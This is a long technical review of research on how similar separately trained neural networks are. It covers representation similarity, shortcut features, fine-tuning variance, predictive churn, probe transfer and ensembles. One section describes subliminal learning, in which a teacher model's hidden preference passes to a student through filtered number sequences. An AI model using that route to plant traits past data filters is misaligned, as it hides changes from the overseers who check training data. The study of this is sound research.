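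More shared training did not remove the internal difference. In five pairs trained for 50,000 steps, it was 0.153 after 10,000 steps and 0.190 at the end. The difference also appeared when both stages of early training included all ten digits and differed only in whether the images were upright or rotated by 90 degrees. In that experiment, all five pairs matched in accuracy, and their internal difference averaged 0.162.

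The difference had little effect on how useful the layers were for classifying digits. Mutlu froze the networks and trained new linear classifiers on one of their layers. With 500 labelled images per digit, the classifiers for the two networks in a pair scored within half a percentage point of each other. With 50 images per digit, the classifiers for the networks that had learned the low digits first scored 0.6 points higher.

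Mutlu suspected that ReLUs help preserve the trace, because a ReLU that is off for an image passes on no learning signal. He replaced them with leaky ReLUs, which always pass on a little. After 50,000 steps, the internal difference was smaller with leaky ReLUs in all five pairs, averaging 0.115 instead of 0.155, but with so few pairs this could be due to chance (p = 0.097).

The experiments are small, with one simple architecture and an easy dataset. They also lack an important baseline, the CKA between networks with the same training order that differ only in seed or, as in Summers and Dinneen's experiment, in a single bit of one weight. So some of the 0.139 may be ordinary variation between runs rather than a lasting effect of early training.

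### Width, depth and data

Wider networks tend to agree more. Nielsen and colleagues trained 20 seeds of small networks at each of five widths, from 16 to 256 units, and both the outputs and the last hidden layers became more alike as width increased. Roeder and colleagues found the same trend in networks that learned to match the top and bottom halves of CIFAR-10 images. They varied the hidden layers from 64 to 8,192 units but always compared a final layer of 64, so the trend cannot be explained by wide layers inflating similarity scores. Spare units make more solutions possible, as Theiss and colleagues found, but these experiments suggest that training usually leads wider networks to more similar ones.

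The effect of depth is less clear. When Roeder and colleagues compared the four sizes of GPT-2, the last hidden layers were more alike than any of the three earlier layers they tested. In Liang and colleagues' AlexNets and VGG-16s, later layers were less consistent than earlier ones. The theorem about equal outputs may explain the difference. It applies to GPT-2's last layer, but Liang and colleagues' bird classifiers had only 200 classes, and the layers compared were convolutional layers well before the output. Neither study varied network depth while holding everything else constant.

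More data generally brings networks closer together. Similarity rose with training set size in Roeder and colleagues' image experiment and in Ren and colleagues' work. The main exception is Liang and colleagues' ResNet-34, which was more consistent when each network was trained on only half the images, but that result may come from a single pair of networks. Fehlauer and colleagues found a similar effect of data within language models. Models trained from different seeds agreed best on frequent tokens and on function words such as "the" and "of". On rare tokens, they ended training further apart than they had begun.

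## Is knowledge that networks share more reliable?

Liang and colleagues argue that knowledge shared between networks is usually more reliable. In their view, the consistent component of a layer represents common and reliable knowledge, while the inconsistent component is mostly unreliable knowledge or noise. They reason that well-trained networks should converge on similar knowledge, so a pattern that only one network has is probably an accident of its training.

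The main experiments test whether a classifier becomes more accurate when it uses only the consistent component. The test images come from the same collections as the training images, so these experiments can't detect a pattern that works only in those collections.

### A weak network and a strong one

The first experiment used the AlexNet that classified 56.97% of the birds correctly and the ResNet-34 that classified 73.09%. Liang and colleagues trained the reconstructing network, g, to compute AlexNet's activations from ResNet-34's, and discarded whatever g could not reconstruct. A new classifier trained on the reconstructed activations was 65.6% accurate, compared with 60.3% for one trained on AlexNet's original activations.

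A gain in accuracy from "cleaning" AlexNet's activations doesn't show that the discarded part was noise, because the cleaned activations come entirely from ResNet-34. Suppose an AlexNet unit should be on for birds with red heads but is right for only 80% of images, while a ResNet-34 unit is always right. The best reconstruction of the AlexNet unit is then 0.8 for red heads and 0.2 for other birds, which a classifier can separate perfectly. Suppose AlexNet also has a unit that detects wing bars, and ResNet-34 has nothing like it. The reconstruction loses the wing bars, but overall accuracy may still rise because the red-head detector is so much better.

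The second experiment tested AlexNet's "blind spots", the part of ResNet-34's activations that g could not reconstruct from AlexNet's. Liang and colleagues added this part to the reconstruction and trained a classifier on the sum, which raised accuracy by 16.1 percentage points. But that sum is, by definition, ResNet-34's own activations. Adding 16.1 points to AlexNet's 56.97% gives 73.07%, almost the same as ResNet-34's accuracy. The experiment confirms that ResNet-34 has better activations than AlexNet, which its higher accuracy already suggested.

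The result also conflicts with the general claim, because the inconsistent component was very useful here. Liang and colleagues call it a "blind spot" rather than "unreliable" only because it belongs to the more accurate network.

### Two networks of equal strength

A fairer test uses two networks with the same architecture but different starting weights. Liang and colleagues reconstructed network B's activations from network A's, then fine-tuned B's later layers on the reconstruction. The table gives the percentage accuracy on the bird images.

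| Layer | Network A | Network B | Order 0 only | Orders 0 to 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 conv4-3 | 43.15 | 42.89 | 45.15 | 45.06 |
| VGG-16 conv5-2 | 43.15 | 42.89 | 44.48 | 44.32 |
| ResNet-18 | 34.74 | 35.00 | 38.16 | 38.23 |
| ResNet-34 | 31.05 | 30.46 | 31.49 | 31.96 |
| ResNet-50 | 29.98 | 31.15 | 30.40 | 31.84 |

With all three orders, the reconstruction beat both original networks in every row, but usually not by much. For ResNet-50, it beat the better network by 0.69 points. The two original networks differed by more than that (1.17 points), so the gain could easily be due to chance.

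Adding g makes the network deeper, which might by itself improve results, so Liang and colleagues took two precautions. They trained g without labels and froze it before training the classifier, so g could not learn to classify birds. They also gave the original networks the same extra fine-tuning of their later layers.

These precautions control for the added layers, but two other explanations remain. The first is that the combined system draws on two trained networks, while each baseline draws on one. The system draws on B because g learned from B's activations, and B had learned from the labels.

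The second is that reconstruction smooths the activations. If A has the same activations for three images but B's are 4, 5 and 9, the reconstruction with the smallest squared error is 6 for all three. Smoothing can help an overfitted network even if some of what it removes is real knowledge. These networks were probably badly overfitted, since they had trained on a small set of photographs without pretraining or data augmentation.

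Having a network reconstruct its own activations could separate these explanations, but the paper doesn't report such a control. It would need some care, because a linear map can copy a layer perfectly without smoothing it. For VGG-16's conv4-3, g failed to reconstruct about 12% of the variance between networks with different starting weights. A fair control would remove a similar amount of variance from a single network without using a second one, for example by dropping the directions with the least variance.

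Training a classifier on the inconsistent component alone would also help. If that component is mostly noise, the classifier should do little better than guessing, which is about 0.5% accurate for 200 species.

### Removing knowledge of other categories

The largest gains came from a different use of the method. Liang and colleagues trained pairs of networks on the 20 categories of Pascal VOC 2012 photographs, then reconstructed one network's activations from the other's to classify six kinds of animal. ResNet-18's accuracy rose from about 37% to 53.5%, and VGG-16's from about 51% to 59.4% or 60.2%, depending on the layer. They also trained networks on birds and dogs together, then kept only the knowledge relevant to one of the two. ResNet-18's accuracy rose from 32.0% to 38.0% on birds and from 14.3% to 16.2% on dogs.

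This is evidence that g can remove knowledge that a new task doesn't need. It is weaker evidence about whether unshared knowledge is unreliable, because both VOC networks had learned to recognise trains. If g trains only on animal pictures, a train detector's output hardly varies, so training does little to make g reproduce it. The choice of training pictures can therefore cause g to remove knowledge that the two networks share.

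### Compression and repeated distillation

Liang and colleagues also used the inconsistent component to study what a network loses when compressed. They took a VGG-16 trained on the birds, pruned it to various degrees, and reconstructed the original's activations from each pruned network's. When they had removed 93.3% of the weights, the part that g could not reconstruct looked like trivial patterns and noise in their visualizations. But pruned networks with a larger inconsistent component were less accurate, so at least some of the lost knowledge probably mattered.

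Average accuracy can hide such losses. In *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?*, Hooker, Courville and colleagues (2019) found that networks with very different numbers of weights had similar overall accuracy but behaved quite differently on a narrow subset of images. If a pruned network fails mainly on unusual birds, for example, the knowledge it lost might seem trivial for most images but be essential for recognizing those birds.

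Liang and colleagues studied distillation in "born-again" networks, a series in which each network learns from the labels and from its predecessor's outputs. They trained a VGG-16 and four successors, then measured how much of the newest network's activations they could not reconstruct from those of each earlier network. This inconsistent component shrank over the generations. They interpret this as knowledge gradually becoming richer.

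The same result could arise because the fourth network taught the fifth directly, while the first influenced it only through three others. The fourth should then resemble the fifth most even if no network in the series learned anything new. Testing reconstruction in the opposite direction would help distinguish the two explanations. If knowledge accumulates, the fifth network should reconstruct the first much better than the first reconstructs the fifth.

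In a related study from Zhang's group, *Explaining Knowledge Distillation by Quantifying the Knowledge*, Cheng, Chen and colleagues (2020) used a measure that doesn't depend on agreement between networks. They estimated how much random noise each small patch of an image could take before a layer's activations changed noticeably. If a patch tolerates little noise, the layer uses it. For most networks, they counted a patch as a "visual concept" if it tolerated at least 18% less noise than was typical of the background. They treated concepts on the bird as relevant to the task and those in the background as mostly irrelevant.

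One layer of a VGG-16 trained by distillation had an average of 43.8 concepts on the bird, compared with 22.5 in a VGG-16 trained directly on the labels. The distilled network also kept more of the concepts it had used at some point in training (66% versus 50%), which suggests it learned more directly.

Much of this advantage probably came from extra data, because the teacher had first trained on ImageNet and the network trained directly on the labels had not. When Cheng and colleagues used a teacher trained from scratch, the distilled network's count fell to 29.6. On photographs of mammals, a distilled network had slightly fewer relevant concepts than the comparison network in one layer (36.0 against 36.5) and more in another (42.7 against 36.4). Distillation can pass on useful knowledge, but how much it helps depends on what the teacher has learned.

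### Useful knowledge that only one network has

Unshared knowledge does not seem to be mostly noise, since even a weak network may have something to teach a strong one. Roth, Thede and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Fantastic Gains and Where to Find Them* by counting the images that one network classified correctly and another got wrong, using 466 pairs of ImageNet classifiers. Even when the first network was up to 20 percentage points less accurate overall, it was right and the stronger one wrong on about 2% of all images. For a network with random weights, the figure was only 0.03%.

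Some of that 2% may be luck, since networks that differ only in random seed also disagree on many images. But the corrections were concentrated in groups of related classes, which suggests that the weaker networks were especially good at certain kinds of images.

Roth and colleagues then tried to transfer this knowledge. For each training image, they compared the probabilities that the teacher and student networks gave to the correct class. If the teacher's was higher, the student learned from the teacher's output; otherwise, it learned from a frozen copy of itself. The student improved in 92.5% of pairs, compared with 32.5% under ordinary distillation, and weaker teachers could help stronger students. This is good evidence that many networks have useful knowledge that others lack.

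### Mistakes that come from the data

Shared knowledge can also be wrong, because networks trained on the same data tend to learn the same shortcuts. Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues (2022) found in *Spurious Features Everywhere* that a bird feeder is visible in 15% of ImageNet's hummingbird training images. They showed four classifiers with different architectures photographs of feeders without hummingbirds, and all four classified them as "hummingbird". Some of these photographs showed bees on the feeder, even though ImageNet has a "bee" class.

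Agreement between networks can rule out accidents of training, but not flaws in the data. Suppose 5% of photographs without a hummingbird show a feeder, and every network calls these "hummingbird". On the other 95%, each network makes the same mistake 10% of the time, independently of the others. The probability that all the networks wrongly answer "hummingbird" is then:

- one network: 0.05 + 0.95 · 0.1 = 14.5%
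- two networks: 0.05 + 0.95 · 0.1² ≈ 6.0%
- three networks: 0.05 + 0.95 · 0.1³ ≈ 5.1%

Adding a second network more than halves the risk, so that part of Liang and colleagues' argument is sound. But even a hundred networks would leave the risk at 5%. If all the photographs show feeders, the networks answer "hummingbird" whether or not the bird is there, so their agreement is no evidence that it is.

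The same is true inside the networks. If two networks both have a unit that detects feeders, g can reconstruct it, so the shortcut ends up in the consistent component, and discarding the inconsistent component doesn't remove it.

The four classifiers agree partly because Neuhaus and colleagues kept only pictures that fooled all of them. Their larger test is more informative. They collected 75 pictures for each of 100 classes, showing a misleading cue without the object itself, and required only two of the four classifiers to be wrong. They then tested many other networks on these pictures. A network's score is the probability that it rates a real example of the class above a picture of the cue alone, so a network that ignores the cue should score 1.

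A vision transformer trained only on ImageNet scored 0.850. The same architecture scored 0.917 when it was first trained on ImageNet-21k, a larger collection in which some of the cues, including bird feeders, have their own classes. Changing the data reduced the problem but didn't remove it. Neuhaus and colleagues conclude that the problem comes mainly from the training set, not the individual classifiers.

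Theory also gives a reason to expect separate training runs to share a shortcut. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026) analyses networks that can solve a task either with XOR or with a simpler cue that usually gives the right answer. During training, the simpler cue eventually suppresses the XOR signal. This always happens when the cue is as closely tied to the answer as the theory allows, so a new random seed would not prevent it.

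Very different methods can share mistakes too. In *Ten Architectures, One Error*, Faghih, Ashrafi and colleagues (2026) trained ten classifiers to identify crops and other land cover from an aerial image with 204 wavelength bands. The ten included several kinds of neural network, a support vector machine and a random forest. All ten misclassified the same 1,156 of the 39,191 test pixels across all five random seeds. If each had independently misclassified 30% of the pixels, the expected number misclassified by all ten would be less than one, even with a single seed.

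Most of the shared errors involved mistaking one particular class for another. Faghih and colleagues attribute the confusion to similar spectra, not to mixed pixels at a border, because the two classes are never adjacent in the image. Language models also make correlated errors, and *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) argues that this is a concern when one model checks another.

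### Predictive but brittle patterns

A feeder is at least visible to a person. Networks can also share patterns that people cannot see. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) demonstrated this in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, using adversarial examples:

1. Take a CIFAR-10 image, such as a dog, and choose another class at random, such as "cat".
2. Alter the image very slightly, until a trained network classifies it as a cat.
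3. Label it "cat", although it still looks like a dog to a person.
4. Do this for the whole training set, train a new network on the result, and test it on ordinary images.

The new network had an accuracy of 63.3%, far above the 10% expected from guessing. The tiny alterations must therefore contain patterns that also help to classify ordinary images. A little information about the true classes can leak into this training set, so Ilyas and colleagues also ran a stricter version that gave every image of a class the same wrong label. Accuracy was still 43.7%, even though anything the network learned from the visible dog would now lower its test accuracy.

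Separately trained networks learn similar brittle patterns. Ilyas and colleagues trained five architectures on the stricter set, made with a ResNet-50. The better an architecture learned from it, the more often adversarial examples made for the ResNet-50 also fooled ordinary networks of that architecture. These patterns are consistent between networks and predictive on ordinary images, but an attacker can reverse them with a change to the image that nobody would notice. Whether they count as reliable depends on whether such changes are expected.

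Later work shows that this sharing has limits. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) made one training set with only the brittle patterns and another with only the robust ones. They trained networks on each set in four ways: with labels, by matching altered copies of the same image, by filling in hidden patches, and by removing noise. They compared how well a linear classifier could use each network's activations with how well it could use those of a network trained the same way on the original images.

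On CIFAR-10, the robust patterns retained at least 79% of the original accuracy under all four training methods. The brittle patterns worked well for networks trained with labels but retained only 31% under the least favourable method. Adversarial examples likewise transferred well between architectures trained with labels but poorly between training methods. Agreement between networks trained in different ways is therefore a stricter test than agreement between seeds. It would not necessarily expose the bird feeder, though, because that is a real object that any of these methods could learn to represent.

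Some adversarial examples fit Liang and colleagues' view of unshared knowledge. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) distinguishes examples that use predictive patterns in the data from "adversarial bugs", which exploit quirks of a particular set of weights. There is no reason to expect a second network to have the same quirks, so comparing networks should help identify these bugs.

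### Agreement among many kinds of network

Comparing networks that differ in training data as well as in method should filter out more of the features that they share by accident. Mahner, Lam and colleagues (2026) compared 162 such vision models in *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models*. For each model, they recorded how similar its activations were for every pair among 22,248 images, and broke these similarities down into 50 dimensions, each grouping images with similar activations. They then measured how consistently each dimension reappeared in the other models.

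The shared dimensions were much easier to interpret. People could find no clear theme in 78% of the least shared dimensions, compared with 4% of the most shared. When people chose the odd one out of three objects, the more widely shared half of each model's dimensions predicted their choice 42% of the time, compared with 37% for the other half and 33% for guessing. The shared half also better predicted activity in a part of the macaque brain that responds to objects.

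However, models with more widely shared dimensions were not more accurate on ImageNet (the correlation was −0.04 across 101 models). Within a model, the less shared dimensions contributed about as much to the overall pattern of similarities as the more shared ones, whereas in GPT-2 the stable autoencoder features mattered more than the unstable ones. Mahner and colleagues' results support a link between how widely a dimension is shared and whether people recognise the concept it represents. But people would also easily recognise a dimension that grouped hummingbirds with bird feeders, so this link does not show that shared dimensions are more reliable.

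## What does inconsistency mean for a model that is transferred?

Developers transfer a network's knowledge in at least three ways: fine-tuning a pretrained network for a new task, training one network on another's outputs (distillation), and applying an explanation or probe found in one network to another. Fine-tuning starts from the original weights, so it keeps much of what the network has learned. Distillation passes on only outputs, and an explanation only describes the original network, so both depend more on what the two networks have in common.

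### Fine-tuning from shared weights

Two networks fine-tuned from the same pretrained weights are much more alike than two trained from scratch. Neyshabur, Sedghi and Zhang (2020), in *What is being transferred in transfer learning?*, trained ResNet-50s to read chest X-rays, starting some from ImageNet-pretrained weights and others from random ones. The table gives the CKA between pairs of networks.

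| Part of the network | Two fine-tuned networks | Two networks trained from scratch | A fine-tuned network and the pretrained original |
|---|---|---|---|
| First convolution | 0.67 | 0.002 | 0.62 |
| Block 1 | 0.82 | 0.009 | 0.46 |
| Block 2 | 0.61 | below 0.001 | 0.29 |
| Block 3 | 0.41 | below 0.001 | 0.19 |
| Block 4 | 0.16 | 0.04 | 0.05 |

The values for networks trained from scratch are surprisingly low, because even untrained early layers preserve much of an image. The contrast between the columns is probably more informative than the individual numbers. The last column suggests that an explanation of a pretrained network's early layers is more likely to hold after fine-tuning than an explanation of its late layers.

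The fine-tuned networks also had more mistakes in common. When Neyshabur and colleagues mixed the weights of two fine-tuned networks in varying proportions, performance did not drop. When they mixed two networks trained from scratch, performance collapsed partway between them, even if both had started from the same random weights.

A collapse after averaging two networks' weights doesn't prove that the networks have learned different things. For example, the "difference" network for XOR has two units with incoming weights (1, −1) and (−1, 1). A copy with the units swapped solves the task in the same way, but averaging the two networks gives both units incoming weights of (0, 0), and the resulting network outputs 0 for every input.

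Fine-tuned language models don't always end up so close together. *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies* (2022) reports that models fine-tuned from the same weights on language tasks fall into a few groups. Straight paths connect the models within a group, and models in different groups tend to generalise differently to unfamiliar data. The researchers looked for a reordering of units that would explain the separation, as one does in the XOR example, but found none.

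Faster learning after pretraining is also weak evidence that a network has kept its knowledge of visual patterns. Neyshabur and colleagues cut the images for the new task into blocks and shuffled the blocks. Even when they shuffled every pixel, which leaves no visual pattern to recognise, the pretrained networks learned much faster than those trained from scratch.

### Equal scores and unequal failures

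Fine-tuned networks that do equally well on ordinary test data can still fail differently elsewhere. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call a training procedure underspecified if it can produce many networks that score about the same on data like the training data. They trained 50 ResNet-50s on ImageNet with different seeds, and fine-tuned 30 copies of a larger network, BiT, from one set of weights pretrained on 300 million images. The BiT copies differed only in the seed and in the initial values of the weights added for fine-tuning.

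They then stress-tested the networks on heavily corrupted ImageNet photographs and on ObjectNet, which shows familiar objects in varied settings and positions. The table gives the average accuracy in per cent, with the standard deviation across networks in brackets.

| Test images | ResNet-50 | BiT |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ImageNet | 75.9 (0.1) | 86.2 (0.1) |
| Pixelated | 19.7 (2.4) | 55.5 (0.8) |
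| Altered contrast | 9.1 (0.8) | 46.2 (1.9) |
| Motion blur | 10.0 (0.7) | 51.5 (0.8) |
| Altered brightness | 60.7 (0.3) | 72.3 (0.2) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9 (0.2) | 52.0 (0.5) |

The ResNet-50s' accuracy varied more than twenty times as much on pixelated images as on ordinary ones. Accuracy on ordinary images barely predicted which networks would handle the corrupted images best, so picking the network with the highest test accuracy would not have helped.

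Two ResNet-50s disagreed on 16.0% of ordinary images and 50.9% of ObjectNet images. For BiT, the figures were 6.4% and 25.3%. Much of the increase comes from ObjectNet being harder, because networks that make more mistakes can disagree on more images. But the networks' accuracies on ObjectNet also varied more than chance would explain, while their accuracies on ordinary images did not. Some networks therefore seem to be better than others at recognising objects in unusual settings.

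An underspecified procedure produces some networks with a given flaw and some without it, and the ordinary test doesn't distinguish them. This differs from a shortcut that every network learns from the data, such as the bird feeders.

D'Amour and colleagues found the same thing in networks designed for clinics. They fine-tuned ten networks to detect eye disease in photographs of the retina, changing only the random weights at the start of fine-tuning. Performance varied more between networks on images from a type of camera missing from the training data than on the ordinary test set. The test for the new camera used only 287 images, but chance alone would rarely produce such a difference (p = 0.007).

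Random seeds still matter for much larger networks. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), one recipe for fine-tuning a model with 35 billion weights to reason in Greek gave average scores of 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4 with three seeds. The weak run scored 35.6 on logic, compared with 56.2 and 54.0 for the others. This spread was larger than the effect of any change to the data or the recipe that the researchers tested. A single run can therefore be misleading, though three runs are too few to show how often such a failure occurs.

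### Changed decisions at the same accuracy

An updated network can be as accurate as the old one and still give different predictions in many cases. The share of cases in which their predictions differ is called predictive churn.

Suppose two networks each answer 95% of 1,000 yes-or-no questions correctly, so each makes 50 mistakes. They agree on every question if they make the same 50 mistakes, and disagree on 100 questions, or 10%, if they share none. If they share k mistakes, they disagree on 2 · (50 − k) questions. If their mistakes were independent, k would average 2.5, and the churn, or the share of questions on which they disagree, would average 9.5%.

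Better accuracy doesn't prevent churn either. In an example from *Predictive Churn with the Set of Good Models* (2024), an update raises accuracy from 90% to 91%, and churn can be anywhere from 1% to 19%. At 19%, the update corrects 100 old mistakes and introduces 90 new ones in every 1,000 cases.

Fine-tuned language models fall well inside these limits. Zhou, Savova and Wang (2025), in *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds on Fine-Tuning*, fine-tuned RoBERTa-large, an older language model, with five seeds for each of 13 tasks. When judging whether a film review was positive, the models were 95.7% accurate on average, and pairs of them disagreed on 1.9% of reviews. If their mistakes had been independent, they would have disagreed on about 8%, so the models shared most of their mistakes. On a harder task, deciding whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, they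 were 68.4% accurate and disagreed on 20.9% of cases.

If someone's case is among those 20.9%, the answer they get depends on the seed. Researchers call it predictive multiplicity when equally good networks give conflicting answers about the same case. When a developer replaces one of these networks with another, users notice the changed predictions, which are called churn. In *Maintaining Stability and Plasticity for Predictive Churn Reduction*, Adam, Haibe-Kains and Goldenberg (2023) argue that new errors on cases the old network got right undermine users' trust. They propose keeping both versions and combining their predictions.

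### Copying outputs or copying activations

Two networks can give nearly the same outputs and still differ in what they can learn next. *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization* examines 278 small transformers, pretrained with different seeds on statements about 5,175 cities, such as how far apart two of them are. The researchers then fine-tuned each transformer to calculate the angle between two lines, each joining a pair of cities. In each fine-tuning example, the four cities were either all in the Americas or all elsewhere. The test examples mixed cities from both groups.

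The networks' pretraining losses were all within a 5% band, but their accuracy on the mixed test ranged from 7% to 50%. The pretraining seed usually mattered much more than the fine-tuning seed. Pretraining loss was a poor predictor of generalisation, since only 2 of the 27 networks with the lowest loss were among the 15 that generalised best.

The researchers tried to give two weak networks the ability of a strong one. Training the weak networks to copy the strong one's outputs on pretraining text brought their predictions closer to its predictions, but their accuracy on the mixed test stayed at about 7% after fine-tuning. When the weak networks instead copied the strong one's fifth-layer activations, both before and during fine-tuning, their accuracy rose to 28% and 27%.

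The result also held for a real language model. Copying deep layers from a strong seed of Pythia-160M to a weak one raised accuracy on unfamiliar two-step questions to 40.3%, compared with 25.6% for a control that copied its own activations. Copying early layers didn't help.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Outputs can also pass on more than they appear to contain. In 2025, Cloud, Le and colleagues reported that a language model can acquire another's preferences from data that never mention them, which they called subliminal learning. Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, describe the procedure:

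1. Instruct a model, the teacher, to love owls, and have it continue short sequences of numbers.
2. Discard every answer that contains anything except numbers in the requested format.
3. Fine-tune a student, which starts from the same weights as the teacher, on the remaining sequences without the instruction about owls.
4. Ask the student to name its favourite animal.

The effect can be very large. *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (Li, Ying and colleagues, 2026) reports that a version of the language model Qwen2.5-7B named cats 3.1% of the time before training and 91.1% after training on numbers from a teacher model instructed to love cats. A control student, trained on numbers from a teacher without that instruction, named cats 2.9% of the time.

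A network with a single weight w shows why the starting point matters. Suppose that for some input, its task output is 2w and an extra output, unrelated to the task, is 3w. Teacher and student both start at w = 1. Learning the task moves the teacher to w = 1.5, which raises its task output from 2 to 3 and its extra output from 3 to 4.5.

Suppose the student is now trained only to match the extra output. To reach 4.5, it also has to move to w = 1.5, which raises its task output to 3 without any training on the task. But if its extra output had been −3w, the student would have reached 4.5 at w = −1.5, and its task output would have fallen to −3.

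Li and colleagues derive a more general version. If teacher and student start from the same weights and each takes one small training step, the student's task outputs change approximately by a positive multiple of MMᵀv, where v is the change in outputs that reduces the teacher's task error fastest and M depends on the weights and inputs. Because vᵀMMᵀv = ‖Mᵀv‖² ≥ 0, the student's outputs can't move in the opposite direction to v in that step, though over many steps this is only a tendency.

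They tested this with handwritten digits. The student saw only random noise and learned to match the teacher's extra outputs. It then classified 75.2% of real digits correctly if it had started from the teacher's weights, and 9.5%, about the same as guessing, if it had not.

The trait may pass from teacher to student through accidental connections in the weights rather than meaningful ones. Hadley and Gultepe (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, added random noise to a model's weights and used the same noisy copy as teacher and student. The change in preference became 1.9 times as large in a Gemma model and 1.3 times as large in a Llama model. Noise should have weakened the effect if it depended on meaningful associations between animals and numbers. One would expect accidental connections to differ between seeds, so subliminal learning may depend largely on connections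 that separately trained networks don't share.

Different starting weights don't completely block the effect. Feng and colleagues trained a Qwen model and a Llama model on the same million number sequences, generated by a Qwen teacher that favoured cats. The Qwen student named cats in 57% to 80% of answers, depending on the settings. The Llama student named them in a few per cent of answers, up from 0 of 1,000 before training.

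Preferences seem to transfer between model families more easily through meaningful text. In a related experiment, a teacher model with a preference for Catholicism answered ordinary questions, and an automatic filter removed answers that showed the preference. Feng and colleagues found that about one in 200 of the remaining answers still contained a word such as "grace" or "reverence". Stricter filtering roughly halved the effect in one comparison.

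Transfer also depends on the training method. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found no transfer when they fine-tuned all of a model's weights. They found it only with LoRA, a method that uses fewer computing resources and restricts each weight matrix to a simple, low-rank change. Feng and colleagues got a similar result with 25,800 examples, where a fully fine-tuned student named cats 3% of the time and a student trained with the simplest kind of LoRA named them 87% of the time. But with 500,000 examples, full fine-tuning also transferred the preference strongly, so the transfer is not just an artifact of LoRA.

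A transferred trait can be easy to miss when a test omits the system prompt (the standing instructions at the start of a conversation) used in training. In one of Nief and colleagues' experiments, a student model's answers named wolves 50.4% of the time with that prompt and 12.9% without any system prompt, not far above the original 8.9%.

Skills, like preferences, can pass from a teacher model to a student through unrelated data. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), a teacher trained to count letters answered ordinary questions unrelated to counting. A student trained on those answers raised its letter-counting score from 27.3% to 59.8%, compared with 95.2% for the teacher.

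Much of the effect may depend on a single direction in the teacher's activations. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reports that removing this direction while the teacher wrote its numbers prevented nearly all the transfer, and that adding it to a model without the instruction was enough to cause transfer.

### Probes and steering directions

Researchers also use such directions to explain and control models. A probe is a direction whose dot product with a layer's activations gives a score for a concept, such as how truthful a statement is. Researchers add a steering direction to the activations to change the model's behaviour.

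Neither can normally move to another model unchanged, because the models' activations have different coordinates and often different widths. Researchers therefore fit a linear map between the two models' activations on the same text, as in stitching.

Probes and steering directions need different conversions. Suppose model B has the same activations as model A except that the second is three times as large. Steering A by (1, 1) adds 1 to each activation, which corresponds to adding (1, 3) in B. But a probe with weights (1, 1) sums A's two activations. To get the same sum from B, we divide its second activation by three, so the weights become (1, 1/3). If the models differ only by a rotation, both conversions give the same result.

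Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, applied the right conversion to each, using Llama, Qwen and Gemma models with 8 to 12 billion weights. They fitted the maps on neutral text and tested two concepts, truthfulness and positive sentiment, from each model to each of the other two. They measured a probe's performance by the probability that it scores a random text with the concept higher than one without it, so guessing gives 0.5. For example, if model B's own probe gets 0.97 and the probe transferred from model A gets 0.90, the transferred probe keeps 0.40/0.47, or 85%, of the performance above chance.

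By this measure, transferred probes kept 81% to 91% of their performance. Steering directions kept 44% to 93% of their effect and did worse than the corresponding probe in 11 of 12 comparisons. Part of the gap comes from the scale, because B's own probes were already close to the maximum score. On a scale without a maximum, probes kept 65% to 79% and still did better than steering directions in 9 of the 12 comparisons. The maps also fitted the concept texts less well than neutral text, so some of the loss may come from the maps rather than from differences between the models.

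A good probe may not even be a good steering direction in its own model. Sadeghi and Becker compared two steering directions for truthfulness: the best probe, and the difference between the average activations for true and false answers. At strengths that disturbed predictions on neutral text equally, the probe changed the models' answers only 21% to 64% as much as the difference in averages did.

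An average success rate can hide complete failures. In *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (2025), directions that make a small Gemma model answer in another language worked well in a larger Gemma for some languages and poorly for others, with few in between.

Other methods fit the map to different data. *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings* (2025) fits it to the weights that turn the last layer's output into a score for each token. Directions mapped this way from Llama models with 1 and 3 billion weights usually had similar effects in a Llama model with 8 billion. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) fits a rotation on some concepts and tests it on others, which guards against a map that works only for the concepts used to fit it.

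Feature labels are harder to transfer than probes, since even two sparse autoencoders trained on the same activations can produce quite different lists of features. A label such as "expressions of purpose" needs to be retested in the second network, on text that should activate the feature and text that should not.

### What to check again

Developers can expect general patterns in the early layers to carry over after fine-tuning, but they need to stress-test each new run because a result from one seed may not hold for another, even with the same training recipe. When they update a network, they also need to compare it with the old one case by case, counting corrected and newly introduced mistakes separately.

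If a distilled student gives similar outputs to its teacher, that is good evidence that the two will behave similarly on similar inputs, but not on different ones. If the student also shares the teacher's starting weights, filtering the training data is not enough to rule out unwanted traits. The student should be tested for them directly, including with the system prompt used in training.

The safest part of an explanation to carry over to a new model is its general claim, such as that a model represents truthfulness as a direction. Finding that direction in the new model requires a fitted map and labelled examples. Even if a probe succeeds, steering still needs a separate test.

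## What does inconsistency mean for an ensemble?

An ensemble combines the predictions of several trained networks, usually by averaging their probabilities or taking a majority vote. This works only if the networks make different mistakes, so an ensemble depends on the same disagreement that is a nuisance when a developer replaces one network with another.

### Why members need to err differently

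Suppose m networks each predict a number, such as tomorrow's temperature. Each network's errors average zero and have variance s², and the errors of any two networks have correlation r. To get the variance of the averaged prediction, add up the m variances and the m(m − 1) covariances, then divide by m²:

[m·s² + m(m − 1)·r·s²] / m² = r·s² + (1 − r)·s²/m

Adding networks shrinks only the second term. With m = 5 and s = 1, the variance is 0.68 if r = 0.6 and 0.28 if r = 0.1. With r = 0.6, the variance stays above 0.6 no matter how many networks are added.

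Voting works in much the same way. Suppose three classifiers each get 10% of yes-or-no questions wrong. If their mistakes are independent, the majority is wrong on 3 · 0.1² · 0.9 + 0.1³ = 2.8% of questions. If the classifiers are identical, the majority is wrong on 10%. Voting can even raise the error rate, to 15%, if exactly two of the three classifiers share each mistake.

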